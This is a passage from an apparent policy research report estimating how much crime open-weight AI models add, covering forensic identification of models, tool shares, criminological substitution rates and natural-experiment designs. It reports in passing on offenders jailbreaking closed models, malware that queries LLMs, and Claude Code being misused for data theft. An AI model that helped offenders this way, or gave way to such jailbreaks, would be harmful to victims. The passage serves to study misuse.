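The simplest check uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so an investigator can compare the hash of every file on a disk with those of known models. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check misses altered and compressed copies. The structure of the file can still narrow down its origin, because model families differ in the number and size of their layers.

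Add-ons often come with a description, but it may be incomplete or false. Africa and colleagues identified the base-model family for 98.1 per cent of the add-ons in their survey from what uploaders had written on the model's page. A copy on a private disk may not come with that page. Only 21 per cent of the files contained detailed records of their training, such as the captions and settings the maker used.

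Two research teams have developed ways to recognise what an add-on depicts without generating images. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) feed random noise into the model with the add-on attached, record the activity in its inner layers, and stop before it produces a picture. A classifier then compares this activity with that of known add-ons. It recognised all 126 abuse add-ons tested, which the researchers could examine only through organisations with legal authority to hold them. With so few examples, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent.

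The classifier also flagged up to 4.2 per cent of harmless files for Flux and under 1 per cent for two Stable Diffusion models. On a platform with 100,000 harmless Flux add-ons and 100 abusive ones, a 4.2 per cent error rate would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of the flagged files would be abusive. On a seized computer with ten add-ons, an investigator would expect less than one false alarm.

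Africa and colleagues classify add-ons using only the numbers in the add-on file, without running the model. To avoid illegal material, they trained add-ons on harmless pictures of adults, young people and children, then tested whether a classifier could tell the add-ons apart. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With seven broader subjects, including birds and textures, the score was 0.976. These results are encouraging but do not measure accuracy on real abuse add-ons.

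Finding a model on a suspect's disk does not prove that the model made the images stored there. Image files sometimes list the model, software and add-ons that produced them, but the IWF notes that users can remove all of this information. Some developers build in a watermark, a faint signal in the picture that identifies the model. Mai and colleagues point out that a watermark in an image on a seized device could show which model made the image and help establish whether the suspect created it or only downloaded it. Studies so far have produced conflicting results on whether further training removes these watermarks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that people can remove or forge watermarks with relatively simple changes to the image.

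The law also limits who can do this work. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that American hotlines are allowed to hold abuse images but not to test whether a model can produce them. The police are allowed to do both, but can lack the money or expertise. In England and Wales, a 2026 act made it a crime to possess an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Police there now have a reason to search for such models and record them as evidence, which could eventually provide better data than any country has. The offence would not cover general-purpose models that someone misused, so investigators would have to record those separately.

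### Malware that names its model

Some malicious programs contact an AI model while they run, so investigators can identify the exact model from the code. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, which sent requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model. That November Google described Promptflux, which called Google's own closed model, Gemini.

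The security company ESET found a third program, PromptLock, in August 2025. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and it used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so a count of criminal malware by model would have to exclude it.

This evidence covers only malware that needs a model during the attack. If an offender asks a model to write a program and then uses the finished program, the code may contain no sign of the model. The name of a criminal tool also may not show which model it runs on. In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on Grok, a closed one.

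Fraud leaves even less to work with, because text pasted into an email carries no record of the program that produced it.

### The tool share on one 4chan board

Casper and colleagues state that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI child abuse imagery, and Bengio and colleagues make the same claim in their 2025 report. Stephen Casper helped write both documents, so they are not independent findings. "Most common" could also mean a share of 40 per cent or 95 per cent.

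Cui and colleagues came much closer to measuring w for sexual deepfakes. They collected posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026 on a 4chan board where people ask for sexual images of celebrities, acquaintances and others, and found 24,105 AI-made images and videos. To identify the model that made each image, they took the top-ranked result from Hive, a commercial detector that ranks the most likely models. For each video, they tested five frames and took a majority vote.

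Hive attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to Flux. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 per cent to Hunyuan. All four families include open-weight models. Cui and colleagues did not try to attribute another 2,363 images made by using AI to remove the clothing from real photographs, because most of each image is genuine and the detector often classifies such images as real.

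Together the four families account for about 58 per cent of all the files. The share made with open-weight models could be higher, because other open-weight models may have made some of the rest, or lower, because Flux's developer has kept some versions closed.

The result also depends on how often Hive names the right model. Cui and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found it the best automated tool for telling AI images from real ones, which is a different task. Africa and colleagues note that methods for tracing an image to its model are hard to check because their developers rarely disclose the tests behind them. If the error rates were known, correcting for them would be easy. Let q be the share of images that a detector labels open-weight, d the share of open-weight images it labels correctly, and f the share of closed-model images it wrongly labels open-weight. Then:

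w = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose q is 0.58. Then w is 0.54 if d is 0.9 and f is 0.2, and 0.71 if d is 0.8 and f is 0.05.

The choice of website affects the estimated open-weight share even more than the choice of detector. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The 4chan board averaged fewer than 600 files a day. Many of the Grok images may have been milder than those on 4chan, but if only a tenth were comparable, adding that tenth would lower the open-weight share from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent.

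An estimate based on dark web forums would instead put the open-source share close to 100 per cent. The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make AI child abuse imagery. Its analysts have seen users warn one another against cloud services such as Grok because of surveillance, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use those services for this purpose. These bans push the estimate up by removing people who use other tools.

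A tool's share can also depend on whether analysts count files or offenders. The most prolific maker on the 4chan board produced 780 items, all of which count in a share of files, but he or she counts only once in a share of offenders. To use a tool share in the formula for marginal harm, an analyst must calculate it for the same acts that N counts.

### A random sample of seized devices

A better estimate for AI child abuse imagery could come from police evidence stores. Researchers working with the police would list all of one year's cases in which officers seized devices and found AI-made abuse images, then choose cases at random and examine all the devices in each. Sampling devices instead would give too much weight to offenders who own several. For each case, the researchers would record every model the offender had used to make the images, including closed ones, and mark the case as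 unknown if they could not tell.

The number of cases, n, depends on the margin of error, e. For a 95 per cent interval:

n = 1.96² × w(1 − w) / e²

Since nobody knows w in advance, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385 cases. For a margin of 10 points, n is 97. If police had only 1,000 such cases in the year, 278 would be enough for the 5-point margin, because the sample would include a large part of the list.

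That margin covers only sampling error. Suppose investigators examine 385 cases and find that 231 offenders used an open-weight model and 77 used only closed ones, but cannot identify the tool in the other 77. Leaving out the unknown cases gives a tool share of 75 per cent. The share would be 60 per cent if all the unknown offenders had used only closed models, and 80 per cent if all had used open-weight ones. The true figure is probably in the upper part of this range, because someone careful enough to encrypt a disk or strip the data from image files has good reason to prefer a private model. Better forensic work would narrow the range more than extra cases would.

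A random sample of seized devices is still not a random sample of offenders, because AI companies' reports lead the police to their own users and not to private ones. Let k be an offender's chance of getting caught when using a closed model, divided by the chance when using an open-weight one. The correction applies to the odds:

True odds of open-weight use = k × odds in the sample

In the example, 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. The table shows what different values of k would imply.

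| How likely closed-model users are to get caught, compared with open-weight users | True tool share |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 60% |
| Equally likely | 75% |
| Twice as likely | 86% |
| Six times as likely | 95% |

Investigators could reduce this bias by recording how each case began. A tip from an AI company can lead only to someone who used that company's service. But if officers search a house for stolen goods and find AI-made abuse images on a laptop, the discovery probably had little to do with which model the person used. An estimate based only on cases like these would need no correction for company tips. There would be fewer such cases, but 97 would be enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and they would be more useful than several hundred cases that mostly began with company reports.

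The sample would also be out of date by the time anyone published it. Devices can wait months for examination, and offenders may meanwhile have moved to a newer model. To detect a change, researchers would need to sort cases by the date of the offence and repeat the study every year. They would need about 356 cases in each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in a tool's share from 60 to 70 per cent from one year to the next.

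For fraud and hacking, such a sample would be much harder to assemble. Many of the offenders live abroad, and police in the victim's country never seize their computers. Raids on large scam centres produce hundreds of devices, often with the scripts and chat records still on them. But the workers in one centre may all use whatever software their bosses installed, so 300 computers from a single raid could count as little more than one observation.

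## Whether offenders would have used another tool

When one way of committing a crime is blocked, some offenders find another. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have studied it for more than thirty years, largely because critics of crime prevention argued that locks and patrols only move crime around. The substitution rate, s, measures one form of displacement, as the fraction of acts done with an open-weight model that offenders would have done anyway with another tool.

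### Displacement and its reverse

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, part of an American series of guides for police, lists five main ways crime can move. Offenders can change the place, time, target, method or kind of crime. A fraudster who uses a closed model because they cannot get an open-weight one has changed method, which criminologists call tactical displacement.

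Prevention can also reduce crime against unprotected targets, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know which targets a scheme covers, or may decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports no sign that the offenders moved on to other likely crimes.

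British crime scientists devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to measure both effects. Let R be the number of crimes in the area where the police act, D the number in a buffer zone around it, and C the number in a comparison area that the scheme does not affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives:

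WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole region. If the scheme worked, the denominator is negative, so a rise in the buffer zone makes the quotient negative, which suggests displacement. A fall makes it positive, which suggests diffusion.

In one deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, crimes fell from 207 to 110 after a police-led scheme. They fell from 178 to 157 in the buffer zone and rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The weighted displacement quotient is (157/318 − 178/308) / (110/318 − 207/308), or −0.084 / −0.326, which is 0.26. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE*, which supplies the counts, gives 0.411 because of an arithmetical error. If crime in the neighbourhood and buffer zone had changed at the same rate as in the comparison area, they would have had about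 214 and 184 crimes. The scheme therefore prevented about 104 crimes in the neighbourhood and another 27 in the buffer zone.

If crimes in the buffer zone had instead risen to 217, the quotient would be −0.32, meaning that about a third of the crimes prevented in the neighbourhood had moved to the buffer zone.

The same arithmetic would give s for a tool. R would count crimes committed with that tool, and D would count crimes of the same kind committed with other tools. s would be the quotient with its sign reversed, or 0.32 in this example. If withholding the tool also reduced crimes committed with other tools, which is diffusion, s would be negative. The calculation would require counts of crimes by tool from before and after the tool disappeared, and almost nobody has them for AI.

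### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of schemes that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluators tested for displacement 572 times and observed it in 26 per cent of the tests. They observed diffusion, in which crime also falls beyond a scheme's intended targets, in 27 per cent. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare amounts, any displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the reduction the scheme achieved.

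Later reviews reach similar results, with one apparent exception. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covers 43 studies of larger areas and reports no significant displacement or diffusion overall. But *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, reports signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55 per cent). Much of this difference could arise because the CREST figure counts studies instead of tests. The studies in the 2009 review averaged between five and six tests each. If each test had an independent 26 per cent chance of showing displacement, about four in five studies would report some.

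None of these percentages estimates s, because they describe how often researchers saw displacement, not how many crimes moved. Evaluators have also paid little attention to whether offenders change methods. Guerette and Bowers found only 49 tests of this, 11 of them positive, and most of the evaluations had designs too weak to measure it reliably. One better study examined gates that closed off the alleys behind houses in Liverpool. Burglars began to enter through the front more often, though not immediately, and burglary still fell substantially.

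Switching is also harder in most of the crimes these reviews cover than it is between AI models. A burglar who avoids a patrolled street has to learn his way around another, while someone who loses access to one AI model can often open another in the same browser. The reasons offenders switch or give up are therefore a better guide to AI misuse than the average rate of switching in street crime.

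### Suicide after the change in British gas

The best-known evidence on substitution concerns suicide rather than crime. The gas piped into British homes once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and in 1963 it accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, by which time almost none involved gas. In most other European countries, suicides were still increasing.

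These figures allow a rough estimate of s. Gas accounted for forty per cent of the 5,714 suicides, or 2,286, which leaves 3,428 by other methods. If the 1975 total included no gas suicides, suicides by other methods rose by 265. Dividing 265 by 2,286 gives an s of about 0.12.

The estimate assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have fallen by 10 per cent, s rises to 0.27, and if they would have risen by 10 per cent, there was no substitution. Yearly figures in Hansard, the record of Parliament, give a similar result for men. Between 1964 and 1973 men's gas suicides fell by 1,089 and their other suicides rose by 209, so s is 0.19. Men's deaths from poisoning by solids and liquids, a plausible alternative to gas, fell from 819 to 699.

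Some people probably did switch to other methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups. Total suicides also rose in Scotland and the Netherlands after the gas became safer there, and Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether that rise had hidden the effect of the safer gas.

Evidence from the arrival of gas supports the same conclusion as evidence from its removal. Gas suicides rose quickly after homes were connected, with no sign that suicides by other methods declined. The arrival of gas is a closer comparison for AI, where the question is also how much harm a new tool adds.

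Clarke and Mayhew concluded that people take their own lives when their restraints weaken and they have a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. They argued that if removing one method can prevent an act as serious as suicide, blocking opportunities should also prevent crimes.

### When the substitute does less harm, or more

In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang suggested that most people who kill with a gun would have found another weapon. Franklin Zimring tested the idea ten years later with Chicago police records. About 12.2 per cent of reported gun attacks were fatal, against 2.4 per cent of knife attacks. Most of the killings began as quarrels, and Zimring argued that many of the attackers had no settled intention to kill, so whether the victim died often depended on the weapon.

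On this view, guns could add most of the deaths even if every attacker would otherwise have used another weapon. In 1,000 gun attacks, about 122 victims die. If every attacker had used a knife instead, s would be 1, but only about 24 victims would have died. The harm of the substitute relative to the original, r, is therefore about 0.2, and guns account for the other 98 or so deaths.

Critics replied that people who want to kill choose guns. If so, the same people would have been deadlier with knives than the average knife attacker. Had they killed 6 per cent of their victims, r would be 0.5 and guns would account for half the deaths. Zimring responded by comparing guns of different calibres, since few attackers choose a calibre according to how much they want to kill. Attacks with a .38 were more than twice as likely to kill as attacks with a .22. In 2018, Anthony Braga and Philip Cook estimated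 that Boston would have had about 40 per cent fewer gun killings if attackers had used only small-calibre guns.

Cook also found that cities with more guns did not have noticeably more robberies, but more of their robberies involved guns and more ended in a killing. Robbers without guns still robbed people, though they tended to avoid shops and other well-defended targets. An investigator who counted only robberies would have concluded that guns made no difference.

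When the opioid painkiller OxyContin became harder to misuse, many people switched to a more dangerous drug. People who misused the pills crushed them to release the whole dose at once, so in August 2010 the manufacturer introduced a version that was hard to crush. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and found that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36 to 13 per cent within two years, while heroin use nearly doubled. Of the interviewees who had misused both versions, 24 per cent had found a way round the new design and 66 per cent had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

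William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later estimated that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one additional heroin death. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula compared states and found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They attributed up to 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill. If two-thirds of users switched and total deaths stayed the same, r was about 1.5. This figure is only an illustration because it combines two different groups of people.

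The case also shows why a value of s measured by removing a tool may be too high for estimating what the tool's release added. Many of these users were already dependent when the pill changed, and some of them would not have been looking for heroin if OxyContin had never gone on sale. Similarly, an offender who has built a business around an AI model will search harder for a replacement than someone who never started.

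### What a method offers and demands

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke explained such differences in 1987 with what they called choice-structuring properties. These are the features of an offence that matter to the person considering it: the reward, the skill, equipment and time required, the chance of arrest, the need for accomplices, and whether it feels repellent. Offenders switch readily when an alternative has similar features and meets the same need, but otherwise they often give up.

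According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals are more likely to switch than opportunists, and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another source than people acting on emotion are to find another outlet. Most offenders prefer methods close to the ones they know.

A private copy of an open-weight model leaves no log on a company's servers, requires no account that could be closed and, once someone has altered it, doesn't refuse requests. Running one takes hardware, some skill, and patience with output that may be slower and worse. How much an offender would lose without it depends largely on whether the request looks criminal. A fraudster can get a polite email about an unpaid invoice from any closed model without arousing suspicion, but someone who wants sexual images of a child needs the privacy and lack of refusals that closed models don't offer.

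### What offenders tell each other on forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on what ordinary cybercriminals do with AI. The researchers searched for AI terms in a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking, fraud and money-making forums, and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

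The researchers sorted the threads into topics by computer and read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 600 of these by random sampling, with 300 spread across the topics. An open-weight model running on their own machines selected the other 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI, but about a fifth of those were unrelated. The model's selection also gave a misleading picture of what most members were doing, which the random samples corrected. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

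Most of the successful use involved ordinary commercial products. Forum members asked ChatGPT and similar services for help with routine programming, often for lawful jobs or hobbies. Experienced programmers saved time, but beginners could not tell when the code was wrong. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or substantially improve malicious code. Many offenders had little need for a model because the forums were already full of ready-made scripts.

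Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT attracted many requests for free access but very few reports of success. People claiming to have developed one such product said it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, an early open-weight model, and that anyone could do as well or better by tricking ChatGPT. They were complaining about press coverage and had reasons to play the product down, but their account fits what customers said. It implies that s was close to 1 for that model at that time.

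Closed models then became harder to trick. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks, or methods for getting round the safeguards, were scarce and stopped working within days or a week. Many began sharing jailbreaks for offline open-weight models, which no developer can update, though they rated these models slower and much less useful.

This shift is evidence for a lower s as well as a higher one. These people had preferred closed models and would presumably have kept using them if they could, but by the time they moved, the closed models were refusing their requests. Without open-weight models, some would have kept looking for jailbreaks, some would have gone back to ready-made scripts, and some would have given up. The study cannot show how many would have done each, but it suggests that little harm was at stake in this group, because few of its members accomplished much with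 either kind of model.

AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume. Members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to write cheap e-books, and to run fake social media accounts. In romance scams and the sale of faked sexual chats, they used it for messages, pictures and cloned voices. Even for these schemes, older substitutes were available. Sellers had long used packs of ready-made photographs and videos, and one member mentioned hiring people in the Philippines to chat.

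A member advertised fake nude images in 2023 at $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to see whether safeguards are working. Prices could also help to estimate s. Suppose that without open-weight generators the same image would cost $5, and that each 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.5 per cent. Purchases would fall to 5^(−0.5), or about 45 per cent, of their former level, so s would be about 0.45. Nobody has measured how buyers of these images respond to price, and people who make their own don't appear in the market.

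### Whether the findings changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 threads. One finding had changed, because from January forum members took up Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate companies did. They used it overwhelmingly for the general software that an illegal business needs, and seldom for anything specific to hacking.

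The other main findings held. Beginners still complained that they could get nothing useful without expertise, and members who finished a project with AI often could not make money from it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate because the companies were closing the simple ones. Members talked more about AI agents, mostly for dull administrative work. Hughes and colleagues still saw no evidence of major disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026.

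The wide use of Claude bears on s because it is evidence that a closed model serves many offenders well enough when their requests look like ordinary programming. It is weaker evidence about requests that closed models refuse. The new sample ended only weeks after the release of GLM-5.2, which can build working exploits. The complaints about weak offline models mostly concern earlier ones, and offenders may rate the current generation differently.

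The forums are open to anyone, so the study misses invitation-only groups, state hackers and people who work alone. Someone who runs a private model to avoid attention may also not discuss it in public. Hughes and colleagues argue that a very useful new method would have produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier methods did. That is a good argument about methods that spread widely, but a few capable groups could keep a method to themselves.

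### Offenders who used closed models

Developers' reports show that more serious offenders have also used closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for not publishing it. In November it described a spying campaign that used Claude against about 30 targets, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Hughes and colleagues note that the model mainly coordinated existing hacking tools, and they cite critics who doubted how much it had achieved.

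These cases show that a closed model was a workable tool at the time, but not that it would have remained one, because Anthropic banned the accounts. An intruder who loses an account can open another under a false name, move to a different company's service or download an open-weight model. Only the last option depends on the release of open weights, and the published reports rarely describe what anyone did after the ban.

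The Grok scandal of early 2026 is the clearest case for images. Users had Grok, a closed model built into the social network X, produce sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. They needed no graphics card or skill. The company restricted the feature after calls to ban the platform.

For those few weeks, many people who might have used an open-weight generator had an easy alternative, so s for this kind of image was high, and it presumably fell when the restrictions came in. The estimate of 3 million Grok images does not measure s, because many of the people who made them would never have installed an image generator. Grok led some people to make these images who otherwise would not have, and an open-weight release can do the same.

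Offenders who make child abuse imagery are warier, and some of their forums ban the use of cloud services. For these offenders a closed model is a poor substitute even when it works, because the company that runs it may report them.

### Plausible values of s

No one has measured s for any kind of AI misuse, so the ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They assume a world with closed models and older methods but no open-weight models. If only one open-weight model were missing, s would usually be much closer to 1.

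| Kind of misuse | Likely substitutes | Plausible s | Share of acts the releases added (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud messages | Closed models, templates, hired writers | 0.85–0.98 | 2–15% |
| Computer intrusion | Closed models, ready-made scripts and tools | 0.5–0.95 | 5–50% |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults and teenagers | Closed image services with weak safeguards, photo editing | 0.3–0.8 | 20–70% |
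| AI-made child abuse imagery | A few closed services, photo editing | 0.05–0.4 | 60–95% |

The range for fraud is the best supported. The requests look innocent, the offenders want money, and they ran the same schemes before generative AI existed. Since closed models usually write at least as well as open ones, r is probably close to 1 too. Voice cloning may belong lower in the range if commercial services check whose voice a customer uploads.

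The range for intrusion is wide because the offenders differ so much. Forum members with ready-made scripts belong near the top of the range. A group that wants a model to attack networks for hours without a refusal or a ban would lose much more without open-weight models, and r could be well below 1 if the group had to do the work by hand.

For deepfakes, s depends on which closed services are lax at the time. Many "nudify" apps would not count as substitutes, since they may run open-weight generators. Photo editing takes more time and skill, so r would probably be well below 1 for people who turned to it.

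Open-weight models probably make the largest difference to AI-made child abuse imagery. OpenAI's thousands of reports to NCMEC suggest that some offenders try closed services, but those services refuse or report many of them. The range leaves out the possibility that some offenders would have sought more photographs of real abuse instead. They would then have switched offences rather than tools, and the substitute could do more harm, as heroin did. Nobody knows how often this would happen, so the added share of AI images is not a reliable guide to the added harm to children.

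We cannot estimate a range for biological or chemical attacks from forum posts and misuse reports, because there are too few cases to show what the attackers would have done without an open-weight model.

Small errors in s matter most when s is high. If the true value for fraud is 0.95 and an analyst uses 0.90, the estimate of added frauds is twice what it should be. The same error at 0.30 changes the estimate by only about 7 per cent. Fraud has the narrowest range of s in the table, but the highest estimate of its added share is still more than seven times the lowest.

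The developers of closed models also affect s. If better safeguards on their services reduced s for intrusion from 0.9 to 0.7, the added share would triple from 10 to 30 per cent, even though the open-weight models and the number of people misusing them had not changed. Total crime might still fall, because the safeguards would stop some offenders who used closed models. An estimate of s made before such a change would soon be out of date.

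Interviews could narrow these ranges. Bennett and Wright asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary, and 43 per cent said they would look for another target. Researchers could ask convicted offenders which tools they had tried before settling on an open-weight model and what they did when a tool failed. The answers would be partly hypothetical, and offenders who get caught may not be typical.

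Investigators could check what offenders say against their seized devices. Suppose that 231 offenders in a sample had used open-weight models, and that 92 of them had also made the same kind of material with a closed model. Those 92, or about 40 per cent, had an alternative that worked at least once. The value of s could still be below 0.4, because some of them may have used the closed model for mild requests and the open-weight model for everything the closed one refused. Investigators would have to compare what each person made with each tool, and in what order.

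## Release dates and removals as natural experiments

A release date lets researchers estimate the harm a model adds without knowing what each offender would have done without it. If crime rises when the model comes out, and would not otherwise have risen, the rise is the harm the release added, whichever tools offenders used. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an event they did not control changed people's access to a tool. The rise measures net harm, since any crimes that defenders prevented with the same model make it smaller. The hard part is showing that crime would not otherwise have risen, and researchers have three main designs for that.

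### Three designs and what each assumes

An interrupted time series uses one run of counts, such as the number of reported break-ins to computer systems each month. The analyst fits this equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the count in month t, and T is the month of the release. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the monthly trend before the release, β₂ the immediate jump and β₃ the change in the trend. εₜ is random variation. Suppose break-ins start at 300 a month and rise by 10 a month. The release comes in month 10, when the trend predicts 400. If the count that month is 450, β₂ is 50. If break-ins then rise by 15 a month instead of 10, β₃ is 5, and six months after the release there are 80 more break-ins a month than the old trend predicts.

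This design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. If the police introduced an easier reporting form in month 10, the estimate of the model's effect would also include the effect of the form.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that the event did not affect. Suppose monthly break-ins rise from 400 to 500 in the affected group and from 200 to 230 in the comparison group. The estimated effect is 100 − 30, or 70 a month. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. If they would instead have changed by the same percentage, the affected group would have risen 15% to 460, and the estimated effect is 40 a month.

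When no single comparison group fits, researchers can build one from several. This is a synthetic control:

Effect in month t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Y₁ₜ is the count in the affected group and Yⱼₜ the count in comparison group j. The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and the analyst chooses them so that the weighted mixture of comparison groups closely tracks the affected group before the event. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used this method to study California's 1988 tobacco law. A mixture of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut matched California's earlier cigarette sales, and by 2000 Californians were each buying about 26 fewer packs a year than the mixture predicted. The method assumes that the mixture would have kept matching California without the law, and that the law did not affect the other states.

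Both designs with a comparison group require people or places that the event did not affect. But an open-weight model becomes available in nearly every country on the same day, and an attacker in one country can break into computers in another. Researchers could compare crimes that a model helps with and crimes that it doesn't, but there is little reason to expect hacking and shoplifting, for example, to follow the same trend even without the model. For most releases, researchers can therefore use only an interrupted time series.

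### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

Some websites, known as booters, will knock a victim's internet connection offline for a few tens of dollars a month. Police have repeatedly seized these sites. Because the seizure dates are known and the attacks leave records, researchers can measure how attacks changed after each seizure.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records from decoy servers and the usage figures that booters publish about themselves. It fitted a negative binomial regression, a version of the time series model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The model uses the logarithm of the expected count, so a β₂ of −0.4 means that attacks fell to e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, of the level otherwise expected. It also adjusted for the seasons, because attacks usually rise around Christmas.

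Seizing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Wider interventions reduced attacks for longer. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter market in 2016, and by about a third for at least ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 sites in December 2018. Collier and colleagues also compared Britain with the United States, in something close to a difference-in-differences. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people that using booters is illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Collier and colleagues count the advertising among the interventions that worked.

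Later comparisons found that these decoys, the Cambridge network, missed most attacks. This doesn't bias a before-and-after study if the decoys always record the same share. If they record a tenth of all attacks, and attacks fall by a third, recorded attacks fall by a third too. But if the police happened to seize the booters that used the decoys, recorded attacks could fall by a third while all attacks fell by only about 3 per cent.

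Other data on the same FBI operation partly guard against that. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like, then examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found a reduction, but it was temporary, and one of the seized booters soon returned at a new address.

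A larger international operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) combined millions of attack records from academic, industry and self-reported sources with visits to the seized sites and chats among users. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, and the second had very little effect. Booters that returned under similar names lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, but total attacks stayed down for six weeks at most, most likely because customers found other booters. A cut of 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks removes only 2 to 5 per cent of a year's attacks.

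Lawfare compares cybercrime takedowns to mowing the lawn, which fits these results. The effects of booter takedowns are unusually easy to measure, though, because there are millions of attacks, several independent networks record them, and the police choose the date. Research on a model's release sometimes has a clear date to work from, but it has none of the other advantages.

### Attacks after the publication of a software flaw

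Publishing a software flaw is closer to releasing a model, because nobody can take the information back and both attackers and defenders can use it. Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing flaws, and economists have tried to measure the effects.

Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used decoy computers to count attacks on particular software flaws. They compared secret flaws, public flaws without a fix, and public flaws with one. On average, the flaws with a fix attracted the most attacks. But once they allowed for the time since publication, they found that releasing a fix for an already public flaw reduced attacks on it, while releasing one for a previously secret flaw caused a spike that gradually faded. The fix shows attackers where the weakness was, and many owners of the software are slow to install it.

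Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. They compared security flaws whose discoverers published them immediately with flaws that went through a more controlled process. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and slightly increased the share of systems that attackers targeted, but it slightly reduced the total number of attacks. A researcher could truthfully report either an increase or a decrease, depending on the measure, so anyone studying a model's release should choose the measure before looking at the results.

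The two studies follow individual flaws, but attackers can choose among many. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a week on each of two flaws. One flaw is then published, and they move 300 attempts to it from the other. Attempts on the published flaw rise by 30 per cent, but a difference-in-differences estimate that used the other flaw as its comparison would show a rise of 60 per cent, because attempts on that flaw fell by 30 per cent. The total is still 2,000 a week. To measure added harm, a study has to count every attack of the relevant kind.

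Publication also helps defenders. Arora and colleagues found that publication made a software company almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A study that stopped soon after publication would record the early attacks but miss much of this benefit.

### GLM-5.3 and its two release dates

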